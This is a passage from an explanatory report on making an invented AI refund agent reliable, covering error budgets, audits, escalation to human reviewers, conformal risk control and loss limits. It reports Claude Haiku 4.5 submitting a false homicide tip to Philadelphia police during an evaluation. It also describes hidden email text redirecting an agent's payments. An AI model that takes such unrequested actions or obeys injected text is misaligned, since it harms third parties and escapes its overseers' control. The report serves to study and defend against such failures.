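Google's *Implementing SLOs* builds the error budget in four steps. The first is to choose an indicator, which is the number of good events divided by all events. The second is to set a target for that indicator, called the service level objective (SLO). The third is to calculate the budget, which is the share of events that can fail without missing the objective. For example, a service with an objective of 99.9% and 3 million requests in four weeks can have 3,000 errors, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of the budget. The last step is to write a policy that states what actions to take when the budget runs out and who takes them.

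For the invented refund agent, the indicator for minor failures is the share of cases without a minor failure. The tolerance of 1 in 100 makes the objective 99%. The agent handles about 83,000 cases a month, so its monthly budget is about 830 minor failures. If 4% of cases have a minor failure, the agent has about 110 a day and uses up the budget in about a week.

Google wants the product managers, developers and operations staff all to accept the objective and the policy. If they won't agree to enforce the policy, they should change the indicator or the objective until they will. Google also prefers a rolling four-week window to a calendar month, because customers don't forget a bad day when a new month starts.

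### Burn rate and alerts

Waiting for the budget to run out would be a slow way to discover a fault. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* instead tracks the burn rate, which is how fast a service is using its budget relative to the pace that would just exhaust it at the end of the period:

burn rate = failure rate ÷ tolerance

| Minor failure rate | Burn rate | How long a 30-day budget lasts |
|---|---|---|
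| 0.5% | 0.5 | 60 days |
| 1% | 1 | 30 days |
| 4% | 4 | 7.5 days |
| 100% | 100 | about 7 hours |

An alert on the last few minutes alone would go off constantly over trivial blips. An alert on the last day alone would keep sounding for hours after staff had fixed the fault. Google therefore requires the burn rate to exceed a threshold over two windows at once. The long window shows that the fault is big enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still happening. These are Google's suggested settings, with the number of minor failures that each would require of the refund agent:

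| Long window | Short window | Burn rate above | Response | Refund failures in the long window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Call an engineer at once | about 16 of 114 cases |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Call an engineer at once | about 41 of 684 |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | Open a ticket | about 82 of 2,740 |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket | about 82 of 8,220 |

The figure of 14.4 comes from a decision to phone someone when a single hour uses 2% of a 30-day budget. Thirty days is 720 hours, so 2% of the budget is 14.4 hours' worth. An agent that suddenly began to fail on 4% of cases would never reach either of the first two thresholds, but it would reach the third within about 18 hours, after using 10% of the month's budget.

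### Failures that look like successes

These rules work only if the company learns of each failure within minutes. A web server returns an error code when a request fails, but a payment system reports success whether the agent paid the right customer or the wrong one.

Error budgets were originally designed for the first kind of failure. Google's *Service Level Objectives* advises every team to track whether its system gives correct answers, but adds that correctness is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, the published policy of a company that hosts software projects, allows 20 minutes of unavailability every 28 days, counting technical errors and slow responses. Such a policy would count a wrong refund as a success if it went through quickly and without a technical error.

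An incident in Philadelphia shows how long a failure of this kind can go unnoticed. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating it might have information about one of them. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached detectives.

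Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the false police tip and similar cases as minimal. But the form was submitted without a technical error, so a monitor that looked for technical errors would not have flagged it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a press report that Anthropic took over two months to discover the tip. If so, most of the delay was in detecting the tip rather than in telling the police.

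A similar delay could use up nearly nine-tenths of the refund company's annual allowance for minor errors. If its agent failed on 4% of cases for 81 days before anyone noticed, it would make about 8,900 such errors.

### Finding failures by audit

The company therefore has to audit by picking finished cases and having someone check them. Google similarly suggests measuring correctness by sampling inputs and outputs and working out the right answers with a separate, probably more expensive method. It also suggests feeding in data with known answers, although this data has to resemble real data.

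Suppose the company audits 2,000 random cases a month. At five minutes each, this is roughly a full-time job for one person. If the agent is exactly at its tolerance for minor failures, the auditor should find about 20. Finding 12 or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the rate was within tolerance, and 29 or more would show that it was outside. A count from 13 to 28 would be inconclusive, so the company will often be unsure whether it has exceeded its error budget.

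Serious failures are much harder to find. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor should find about one every five months. A month without any would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 670, which is 15 times the tolerated rate.

Importance sampling can help with audits as well as tests. Suppose that 5% of cases, such as bulk refunds and refunds in foreign currencies, produce 80% of the serious failures. The table shows what three ways of dividing 2,000 audits would achieve if the agent were at its tolerance, with a true total of 8.3 serious failures a month:

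| Risky cases audited | Ordinary cases audited | Serious failures found a month | Standard error of the estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 0.2 | about 19 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2.6 | about 19 |
| 630 | 1,370 | 1.0 | about 12 |

The first row shows what a random sample would contain on average. The sample in the second row has 13 times as many failures, but its estimate of the total is no more accurate. A failure gets a weight of 2.6 if it is among the risky cases but 198 if it is among the ordinary ones, so a single failure found among the ordinary cases would dominate the estimate. The third row divides the audits in proportion to each group's size times the square root of its failure rate, which is the standard way to get the most accurate total.

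The second plan is better for finding out what goes wrong, and the third is better for measuring how often. Even the third plan's standard error is larger than the number it estimates, though over a full year it would put the total at 100 failures, give or take about 41. An AI grader could screen many more cases, but the company would have to allow for the grader's mistakes.

### Noticing that the rate has risen

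A manager who recalculated the failure rate after every audit, and reacted whenever it went above 1%, would spend much of the year reacting to chance variation. A sequential test uses a threshold that accounts for the repeated checks. A common version is the cumulative sum chart, which factories have long used to monitor defects.

The chart keeps a running score. For minor failures, each audited case that failed adds 68 points and each correct one subtracts 1, but the score never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 416. Seven failures in 60 audited cases would trigger it, as would 15 in 600.

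The points come from comparing two possibilities, that the agent fails on 1% of cases or on 2%. A failure is twice as likely under the second, and a correct case is slightly less likely:

failure: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) = 0.693

correct case: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) = −0.0102

Dividing both by 0.0102 gives 68 and −1. At 2,000 audits a month, an agent exactly at its tolerance would cause a false alarm about once a year. If its failure rate doubled, the alarm would take about two weeks on average, and if it rose to 4%, three or four days. A threshold of 346 would detect a doubling two or three days sooner but cause a false alarm about every six months.

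The same method can monitor serious failures if the company applies it to the 1,600 risky cases. If it is set to give a false alarm about every nine months, it would detect a doubling of the rate in about six weeks. With 2,000 random cases instead, detection would take a year and a half. But a chart of only risky cases would miss a new fault that affected only ordinary ones, so the company should keep auditing those. Auditors find so few serious failures that somebody should also investigate each one. Google similarly says that for services with little traffic, a single failed request may be worth investigating if it matters enough.

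### Separate budgets, and none for severe failures

An agent needs a separate error budget for each level of severity, because a single budget, like a single failure rate, would hide differences in cost. For example, 400 minor and 200 serious failures in a month would fit within a combined budget of about 840 failures but cost $408,000, most of the year's loss budget. Google similarly recommends different objectives for requests of different importance, such as 99.99% for premium customers and 99.9% for free ones. If the company has split its tolerance for minor failures between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, each of those needs its own budget too.

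The budget for serious failures is about eight a month, small enough for luck to matter. Even if auditors could find every failure, an agent failing at exactly the tolerated rate would exceed the budget in about 45% of months, and one failing at half that rate would exceed it in about 3%. Google's advice to set a stricter objective internally than the one promised to customers makes sense here, because it leaves a safety margin.

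A budget for severe failures would be useless. The tolerance of 1 in 10 million allows 0.008 a month, so the first severe failure uses up ten years' allowance, and no burn-rate alert can warn of it beforehand. The company should instead stop the agent after any severe failure and review what happened. As in testing, even one severe failure is good reason to suspect that the true rate is too high. If a later check blocks a million-dollar payment the agent ordered, the company should hold the same review, even though it lost no money.

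Google's *Embracing Risk* distinguishes between two kinds of failure in an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to appear, engineers should fix the problem quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it is appropriate to take the whole service down while they debug the problem.

### What happens when the budget runs out

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a policy for a mobile game. If the team exceeds its four-week error budget, it must halt all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its objective. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review that includes at least one top-priority fix. The chief technology officer settles disputes. Thurgood adds that the policy is not a punishment.

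Not every company applies a freeze automatically. Google Cloud describes an outage that used 70% of a service's 30-day error budget and helped push the service over that budget. Even then, the policy required no further action if the engineers judged that kind of fault to be rare enough or adequately dealt with.

Freezing changes is a sensible response for ordinary software because, according to Google's *Introduction*, changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages. It may do little for an agent. If customers have discovered a new way to cheat, a frozen agent will go on paying them. The refund company's policy also needs to reduce the work the agent does, for example:

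| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One fault causes more than about 170 minor failures (20% of the month's budget) | The manager writes a review with at least one fix |
| The agent overspends its minor budget | The manager freezes changes other than fixes, and reverses the latest change or gives the worst type of case to clerks |
| The agent overspends its serious budget | Clerks take over the affected types of case until the chief risk officer agrees to return them |
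| Any severe failure | Staff stop the agent, and it restarts only after a review and the chief risk officer's approval |

The policy must define what counts as overspending the error budget when an audit is inconclusive. For minor failures, the company could act on the best estimate, since an unnecessary freeze does little harm. For serious failures, it could act on the alarm from the sequential test, because the estimate of their total is so unreliable.

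### Does a budget encourage failures?

One objection to error budgets is that people will spend them, and Google's engineers don't deny this. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) compare an error budget to a household budget, which is fine to spend but not to exceed. Google has even taken its Chubby service offline on purpose because it had been so reliable that other teams were starting to depend on it never failing.

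Google argues that perfect reliability is the wrong aim for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. Each further improvement costs more, and users can't tell 99.99% reliability from 99.999% when their own phones and internet connections fail more often than that. Without an error budget, developers push for faster releases, operations staff push for fewer, and the better negotiators win. Developers who have nearly used up a budget will ask for more testing themselves, because they don't want to lose their next launch. Google calls such a team "self-policing", but says this depends on the reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch.

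The argument about incentives applies fairly well to agents. If using up the error budget would delay giving the agent new types of case, a manager who wants to add them has a reason to keep its failures down. The argument that users won't notice failures is much weaker for agents. A customer wrongly denied a $20 refund has lost $20, however unreliable her phone is, and nobody should schedule wrong refunds to keep customers from expecting too much. An agent's error budget is better understood as an upper limit on failures.

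A budget also gives people a reason to hide failures. Google relies on its monitoring system for a neutral measure of downtime, but an auditor has to judge whether a refund was wrong and how serious the mistake was. A manager who is close to the limit may be tempted to classify serious failures as minor. Thurgood's policy covers a similar problem. If errors that should have counted were put in the wrong category, and would have taken the service over its budget, the team must work on reliability anyway. The refund company should also have its auditors report to someone other than the agent's manager.

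### Few published results

Tools for giving agents error budgets already exist. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, includes an example for a customer-support agent with a target of 99.5% of tasks correct over 30 days. It sends a warning when the burn rate reaches 2 and calls someone at 10. Another example automatically restores an agent's previous version if the burn rate exceeds 5 or the agent breaks any policy. With these settings, a 4% failure rate for the refund agent would trigger a warning but no automatic rollback.

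These are sample settings, and Microsoft gives no figures from an agent in use. GitLab has a real policy, with monthly reports and restrictions on teams that exceed their error budgets for three months in a row, but it covers ordinary software. No organisation seems to have published an error budget for an agent's wrong decisions along with a record of how often the agent exceeded it and what happened next. The refund company would have to calculate its first alert thresholds, then adjust them after a few months of its own audits.

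## When an agent must hand a case to a person

An error budget takes work away from an agent after it has failed too often. A company can also act earlier by making the agent pass its riskiest cases to a person before paying anyone. In an invented example, a company handles 1,000,000 refunds a year, and a clerk's review costs $4. Reviewing every refund would cost $4 million a year and prevent at most $500,000 of losses from an agent that is within its tolerances. The company therefore needs an escalation threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the agent must pass a case to a person.

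### What a review is worth

A review is worth paying for when

chance of failure × loss per failure > cost of review

For a serious failure, which costs $2,000, the threshold is $4 ÷ $2,000, or 0.2%. That assumes the clerk catches every failure. If clerks catch only 70%, each review prevents less loss, and the threshold rises:

threshold = cost of review ÷ (catch rate × loss per failure) = 4 ÷ (0.7 × 2,000) ≈ 0.29%

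So the worse the reviewers are, the fewer cases they should get. Clerks can also make mistakes on good cases. If a clerk turned one good case in 1,000 into a serious failure, that would add about $2 to the cost of every review, and the threshold would rise again, to about 0.43%.

With the same 70% catch rate, the threshold is about 29% for minor failures and about 1 in 175,000 for severe ones. A single case can carry all three risks, so the agent should add up their expected losses and hand the case over if the total exceeds $5.71. The average case has an expected loss of 50 cents, so the agent has to pick out cases with more than 11 times the average expected loss.

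### Triggers based on the action

Many companies use simpler triggers, such as the size of a payment, whether anyone can reverse it, or the type of action. These work well when the possible loss varies a lot from case to case. Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 refund cases is a bulk refund and that 1 in 1,000 of those goes severely wrong. Reviewing all 100 bulk refunds would cost $400 a year and, at a 70% catch rate, cut the expected loss by $70,000. The company doesn't need to predict which bulk refund will go wrong. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce the rule, so it still works when the agent is confidently wrong.

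But a fixed trigger ignores how likely a failure is. It treats a routine $600 refund the same as a suspicious one, and a fraudster who learns that clerks review everything above $500 will ask for $499. Most refunds are ordinary, and for these an estimate of risk is more useful because the amount is a poor predictor of which ones will go wrong.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared the two kinds of rule in a simulation of agents taking 20 actions per task. Some actions only read data, some were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The rules ranked the actions differently and sent the top ones for extra checks, using the same amount of computation. The strongest check for an irreversible action was human approval.

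| Actions ranked by | Tasks with a harmful failure | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Size of the consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Chance × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL, which also weighs the cost of each check | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Ranking by the chance of failure alone did worst. The crude rule based on consequences had the fewest tasks with a harmful failure, but it allowed more total harm than the rules that used both the chance of failure and the consequences. CASEL did about as well as simply multiplying the two, with roughly 30% fewer approvals. Matching the check to whether an action was reversible mattered most. Without that, CASEL's share of tasks with a harmful failure rose to 15.53%.

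These results depend on the assumption that a person's approval removes 96% of failures. Zhang and colleagues chose that figure rather than measuring it, and it makes the rules that send people the most work look better than they are.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate phones by tapping and typing. Adding fixed, hand-written triggers to one agent raised its rate of harmful actions from 3.6% to 24.4%, because the triggers didn't fit the variety of screens it met. Triggers are easier to write for refunds, since the amount is always a number in a known field. The refund company should probably have a person review every bulk refund and use estimated risk to decide which other refunds need review.

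### Calibration and discrimination

A rule based on estimated risk needs estimates that are calibrated and that discriminate between cases. Estimates are calibrated if they match actual failure rates, so that about 1% of the cases given a 1% chance of failure do fail. They discriminate if cases that fail tend to get higher risk estimates than cases that don't. An agent that put the risk of serious failure at 1 in 10,000 for every case could be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would be useless for this rule because no case would reach the threshold.

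Poor calibration is dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong. The table shows an agent that obeys the 0.29% threshold in every case, with clerks who catch 70% of serious failures:

| Stated risk | Cases a year | Who decides | Serious failures left if the stated risk is right | If the true risk is three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 950,000 | Agent | 19 | 57 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | Agent | 40 | 120 |
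| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Clerk | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 89 | 267 |

The tolerance allows 100 serious failures a year. The overconfident agent has 267, although it handed over every case that it should have according to its own estimates.

If the estimates were corrected, the clerks would also take over the middle group's 40,000 cases, because that group's true risk is 0.3%, just above the threshold. That would reduce failures to about 183, still well over the tolerance. The threshold selects the reviews that pay for themselves, so an agent can follow it perfectly and still be too unreliable for the board.

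An agent's estimate of its own reliability could realistically be off by a factor of three. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had each model review its own solutions and estimate the chance that each was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination (AUROC) |
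|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The predictions understated the chance of failure by a factor of 1.9 to 3.4. The reviews were also barely better than guessing at separating successes from failures, as measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Estimates made before the work began, using only the task description and existing code, scored slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks that difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence.

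Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. A company can compare an agent's past estimates with outcomes and fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this cut the average gap between stated and real success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But the curve keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats agents' stated confidence as useful for ranking cases, but not as a probability until someone recalibrates it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates confidence from signals across the agent's whole run, which could in principle improve the ranking too.

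These models are old, but the Princeton reliability study found a similar split in newer ones. Calibration had improved, but discrimination had not improved on one of the study's two benchmarks.

Review is very expensive when risk scores do a poor job of separating failed cases from good ones. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.6 means that reviewing the riskiest 10% of cases would cover only about 18% of the failures. For a refund agent with 100 serious failures a year, those reviews would cost $400,000 and save about $25,000. An AUROC of 0.9 would be much better than any in the table, but reviewing the riskiest 1% of cases would still barely break even, costing $40,000 and preventing about $43,000 of serious losses.

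### Selective prediction

Statisticians call it selective prediction when a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. Answering fewer cases can lower selective risk, but only if the model abstains on cases where its loss would be higher than average.

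There is a minimum price even for a model that knows exactly which cases it will get wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share it must hand over as

(failure rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

If the refund agent made minor errors in 4% of cases and the limit on the cases it kept was 1%, it would have to hand over at least 3% of its cases, or about 30,000 a year. A real agent has to hand over more, because it will also hand over some cases it would have got right. The formula is a quick way to reject an agent before spending money on a better risk score.

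Real agents can be far from this minimum. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the hand-over rule that met a reliability target with the least clinician review. Their 750 cases were audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and the rule determined whether a clinician should review the verdict. They chose each rule on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on others.

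Of the 16 agents tested, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Kotte's formula gives a minimum review rate of 4% to 5% for both. Some of the gap between that minimum and the actual rates is a margin for statistical uncertainty, but much of it probably arises because the agents' confidence is a poor guide to which cases they got right. A company that compared these agents by accuracy alone would see almost no difference and could end up paying for a third more reviews. The 76% target is also far below what the refund company could accept.

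### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a procedure for setting the threshold from past cases, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The company needs *n* calibration cases with known outcomes that nobody used to build the risk score. For each possible threshold, it counts the failures that the agent would have kept because their risk scores fell at or below it. It then picks the highest threshold for which

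(failures kept + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

and hands over every new case that scores above it. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a failure too. With 2,000 calibration cases and the 1% tolerance for minor failures, the threshold can rise until the agent would have kept 19 failures, since 20 ÷ 2,001 is just under 1%.

The formula also shows when there is too little data. Even if the agent would have kept no failures, the left side is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is at most 1 in 10,000 only if *n* is at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the company would have to hand over everything under this procedure. The severe tolerance of 1 in 10 million requires at least 9,999,999 cases.

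Conformal risk control needs 9,999 calibration cases, compared with 30,000 clean trials to test the serious tolerance directly, but its guarantee is weaker. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the limit holds on average over both the new case and the calibration cases the company happened to draw. If many companies ran the procedure, their average rate of kept failures would be within the limit, but some companies' rates would be above it. With exactly 9,999 cases and an agent that needs the threshold to stay within tolerance, a company has about a 37% chance of ending up above the limit. The direct test keeps the equivalent chance to 5%.

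The limit applies to failures as a share of all cases, including those the agent hands over. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of the actions an agent carries out alone are harmful, but their formula divides those harmful actions by all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent carried out only half of its proposed actions alone, up to 2% of those it carried out could be harmful. The formula's version is the useful one for the refund company, because the company's tolerances are also shares of all cases.

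One condition that matters in practice is that handing over more cases must never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that without this condition the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. The condition holds if reviewers are perfect, but it can fail if they make mistakes on cases the agent would have got right, or if a longer queue makes them careless.

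Second, new cases must resemble the calibration cases closely enough that their order wouldn't matter (statisticians call this exchangeability). Kotte tried the method with six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. When he calibrated on one dataset and tested on another whose failure rate was above the target, the results missed the target in 14 of 16 such tests. A new scam or a new returns policy could make the refund agent miss its target too.

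Even when both conditions hold, a low average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group of dangerous cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines hidden text in an email that changes the account an agent pays. Recipients and accounts made up about 12% of the fields the agents filled in, so a 1% limit across all fields would allow failures in up to about 8% of recipients and accounts. In one test with a 10% overall limit, the overall rate was 2.9%, yet every attacked recipient or account got through.

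Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each kind of field. Across six models, this kept failures in the recipient and account fields to at most 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. But the agents completed little of their legitimate work, scoring 9% to 15% on usefulness. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22 calibration examples, too few for a separate threshold. The refund company would have the same problem with bulk refunds, because a separate limit of 1 in 1,000 needs 999 of them, which would take ten years to collect.

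CORA, a safeguard for phone agents, scores each proposed action, carries out those below a conformal threshold, and sends the rest to a second model that decides whether to stop, reconsider or ask the user. Its guarantee held on data like its calibration set. On 150 separately written dangerous tasks, its interventions scored 85% on a measure that combines dangerous actions caught with needless interruptions avoided, against 40% for the agent it was built on. But its rate of harmful actions was 4.4%, slightly higher than the original agent's 3.6%. Feng and colleagues point out that agents can score well on harm by giving up early. That is a fair point, but a company using CORA to reduce harm would not have achieved that on these tasks.

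### What reviewers miss

All these methods assume that a person will handle a case well once they have it, but measurements of reviewers are less encouraging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced group got 46% right and the least experienced got 20%. Classifying mammograms involves judgement, and a wrong refund may be easier to spot.

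People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening airport luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Among refunds just above the 0.29% threshold, about 1 in 350 would be a serious failure, so a catch rate of 70% may be optimistic for the clerks who review them. A lower catch rate would justify a higher threshold, which would send clerks fewer but riskier cases, and people are better at catching failures in those.

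Too many approval requests also make reviewers less careful. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, but a stream of pointless alerts teaches people to click past the important ones too. If the refund company required approval for each of an agent's 20 actions, clerks would face 20 million requests a year. Even at ten seconds each, which is too short to read the case, the requests would take about 30 people to handle.

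The company can't simply multiply the agent's error rate by the clerk's to estimate how often both will be wrong, just as it couldn't multiply the miss rates of its payment controls. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and a clerk working alone is wrong in 1%, multiplying gives 1 case in 10,000. But if 1% of cases fall under a confusing clause in the returns policy, and the agent and the clerk each get half of those wrong, both will be wrong in about 1 case in 400, which is 25 times as often. The overlap would be larger still if the clerk saw the agent's answer first, as the radiologists did.

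Replacing the clerk with another AI model doesn't remove the problem. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict, before the work began, whether each task would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of tasks. Only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct.

### Regulators' doubts about human review

Financial regulators began to voice similar doubts in 2026. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a person in the loop. In its June draft, the FSB warned about staff who rely too much on AI or approve whatever an agent recommends. It considers oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter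 controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB also warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could step in.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the draft as accepting that people can't review every decision as agents multiply. People would set an agent's boundaries, and other AI systems would monitor the agent and alert people. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects a similar shift. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the regulator's review describes people moving from doing tasks themselves to granting permissions and overseeing outcomes.

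In its final practices in October, the FSB nevertheless asked for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. This may be consistent with the earlier position, because a person who adds little by approving everything may add a lot when shown only the cases that matter. Even if clerks caught just one in ten of the severe failures in bulk refunds, reviewing all 100 refunds would save $10,000 a year at a cost of $400.

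People can also review an agent's rules rather than its individual cases. The Asian Banker describes a bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts, who could never check the transactions one by one, approve every rule before it takes effect. Similarly, if a clerk at the refund company had read each new version of the returns policy before the agent used it, they might have caught the garbled one that spoiled a whole day's refunds.

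Reviews also provide the known outcomes needed for calibration, but only random audits can provide them for cases the agent wrongly classifies as safe.

The company should measure how well people review the cases it gives them. The FSB's draft suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, but it can take many cases to distinguish a poor reviewer from a competent one who has seen few failures. If 1 in 100 reviewed cases contains a serious failure and a clerk catches 70% of them, there is still a 12% chance that the clerk will find nothing in 300 cases. Over 1,000 cases that chance falls to about 1 in 1,100, so an unbroken run of 1,000 approvals would be hard to explain by luck. Planting known failures is a quicker test. If a clerk catches nine out of nine, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the clerk catches at least 70%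 of failures of that kind.

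## Loss limits and staged release when the failure rate cannot be shown

Neither testing nor review by clerks can show that the refund agent's severe failures are within the tolerance of 1 in 10 million cases, but the company can limit how much a failure costs. A loss limit is an enforced cap on what an agent can spend, change or lose in one action or one period. If ordinary software prevents the agent from paying out more than $5,000 in any one case, the agent can't lose $1,000,000 in a single payment, even if it badly misreads the request.

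In its draft practices, the FSB made a similar suggestion for AI that is hard to explain. A firm can choose a more explainable system where feasible, or "consider compensating controls". A cap is one such control, and it works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do.

### Choosing the limits

Suppose the refund agent normally pays out about $100,000 a day. (The company and all its figures are still invented.) It could have these limits:

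| Limit | Setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $500, with clerks approving every bulk refund | Several wrong payments in one case |
| Per case | $5,000 | Many bad cases in one day |
| Per customer | $5,000 a month | A fraudster opens many accounts |
| Per day | $200,000, then the agent stops | A small excess every day |
| Permissions | Refunds go only to the card that paid, up to the purchase price | Refunds for goods that nobody returned |

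The daily limit would have helped most on the day of the garbled returns policy, when serious failures cost $5.5 million. If those losses were all overpayments, the limit would have stopped the agent after about 100 cases, in less than an hour, with $200,000 lost. A person should have to restart the agent, because if the limit reset automatically at midnight, the agent could lose another $200,000 the next day.

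Restricted permissions are even better where practical, because they eliminate a kind of failure. For example, an agent that can only refund the original card can't send money to a stranger's account.

The company can also make payments easier to undo by issuing store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, whereas it may never recover a bank transfer. Alternatively, it can hold every payment for 24 hours before the money leaves, though every customer then waits an extra day. The delay helps with a fault that affects every case, because an auditor who checks a few dozen cases a day would notice it almost at once. It does little about a single rare mistake, because at 2,000 audits a month the auditor sees only about 1 in 42 payments.

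Limits can also be too tight. If refunds triple after Christmas, the agent will reach its daily limit every day, and staff who are tired of restarting it will probably raise or remove the limit. The company should set a higher limit for January in advance.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented example of a limit that existed but didn't stop anything comes from stock trading. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its order router, which used no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

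*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains the fault. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Engineers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and the setting still activated it on the eighth server.

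| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's systems start sending staff automatic emails about a Power Peg error, 97 of them before trading opens. Nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server starts sending orders and doesn't stop. |
| Seconds later | The account holding the unwanted shares passes its $2 million limit. Trading continues. |
| After one minute | Knight has made about 89,000 trades and built up about $150 million in unwanted positions. |
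| After about 45 minutes | Knight has made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It holds $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and has sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. |

The SEC gives only totals, so the two middle rows assume a steady pace. The pace was probably slower at first, because staff looking for the fault later removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

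Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. All of this came from 212 customer orders.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. But their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raise alerts or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but it hadn't connected one to this account.

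Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. An automatic stop at the existing $2 million limit might have kept the loss to about $140,000, if the percentage loss had been the same, and Knight wouldn't have needed to know how often its router failed.

### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop certain orders before they reach the market. The table takes its main requirements from the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) and adds an equivalent for the refund agent:

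| What a broker's controls must do | Equivalent for refunds |
|---|---|
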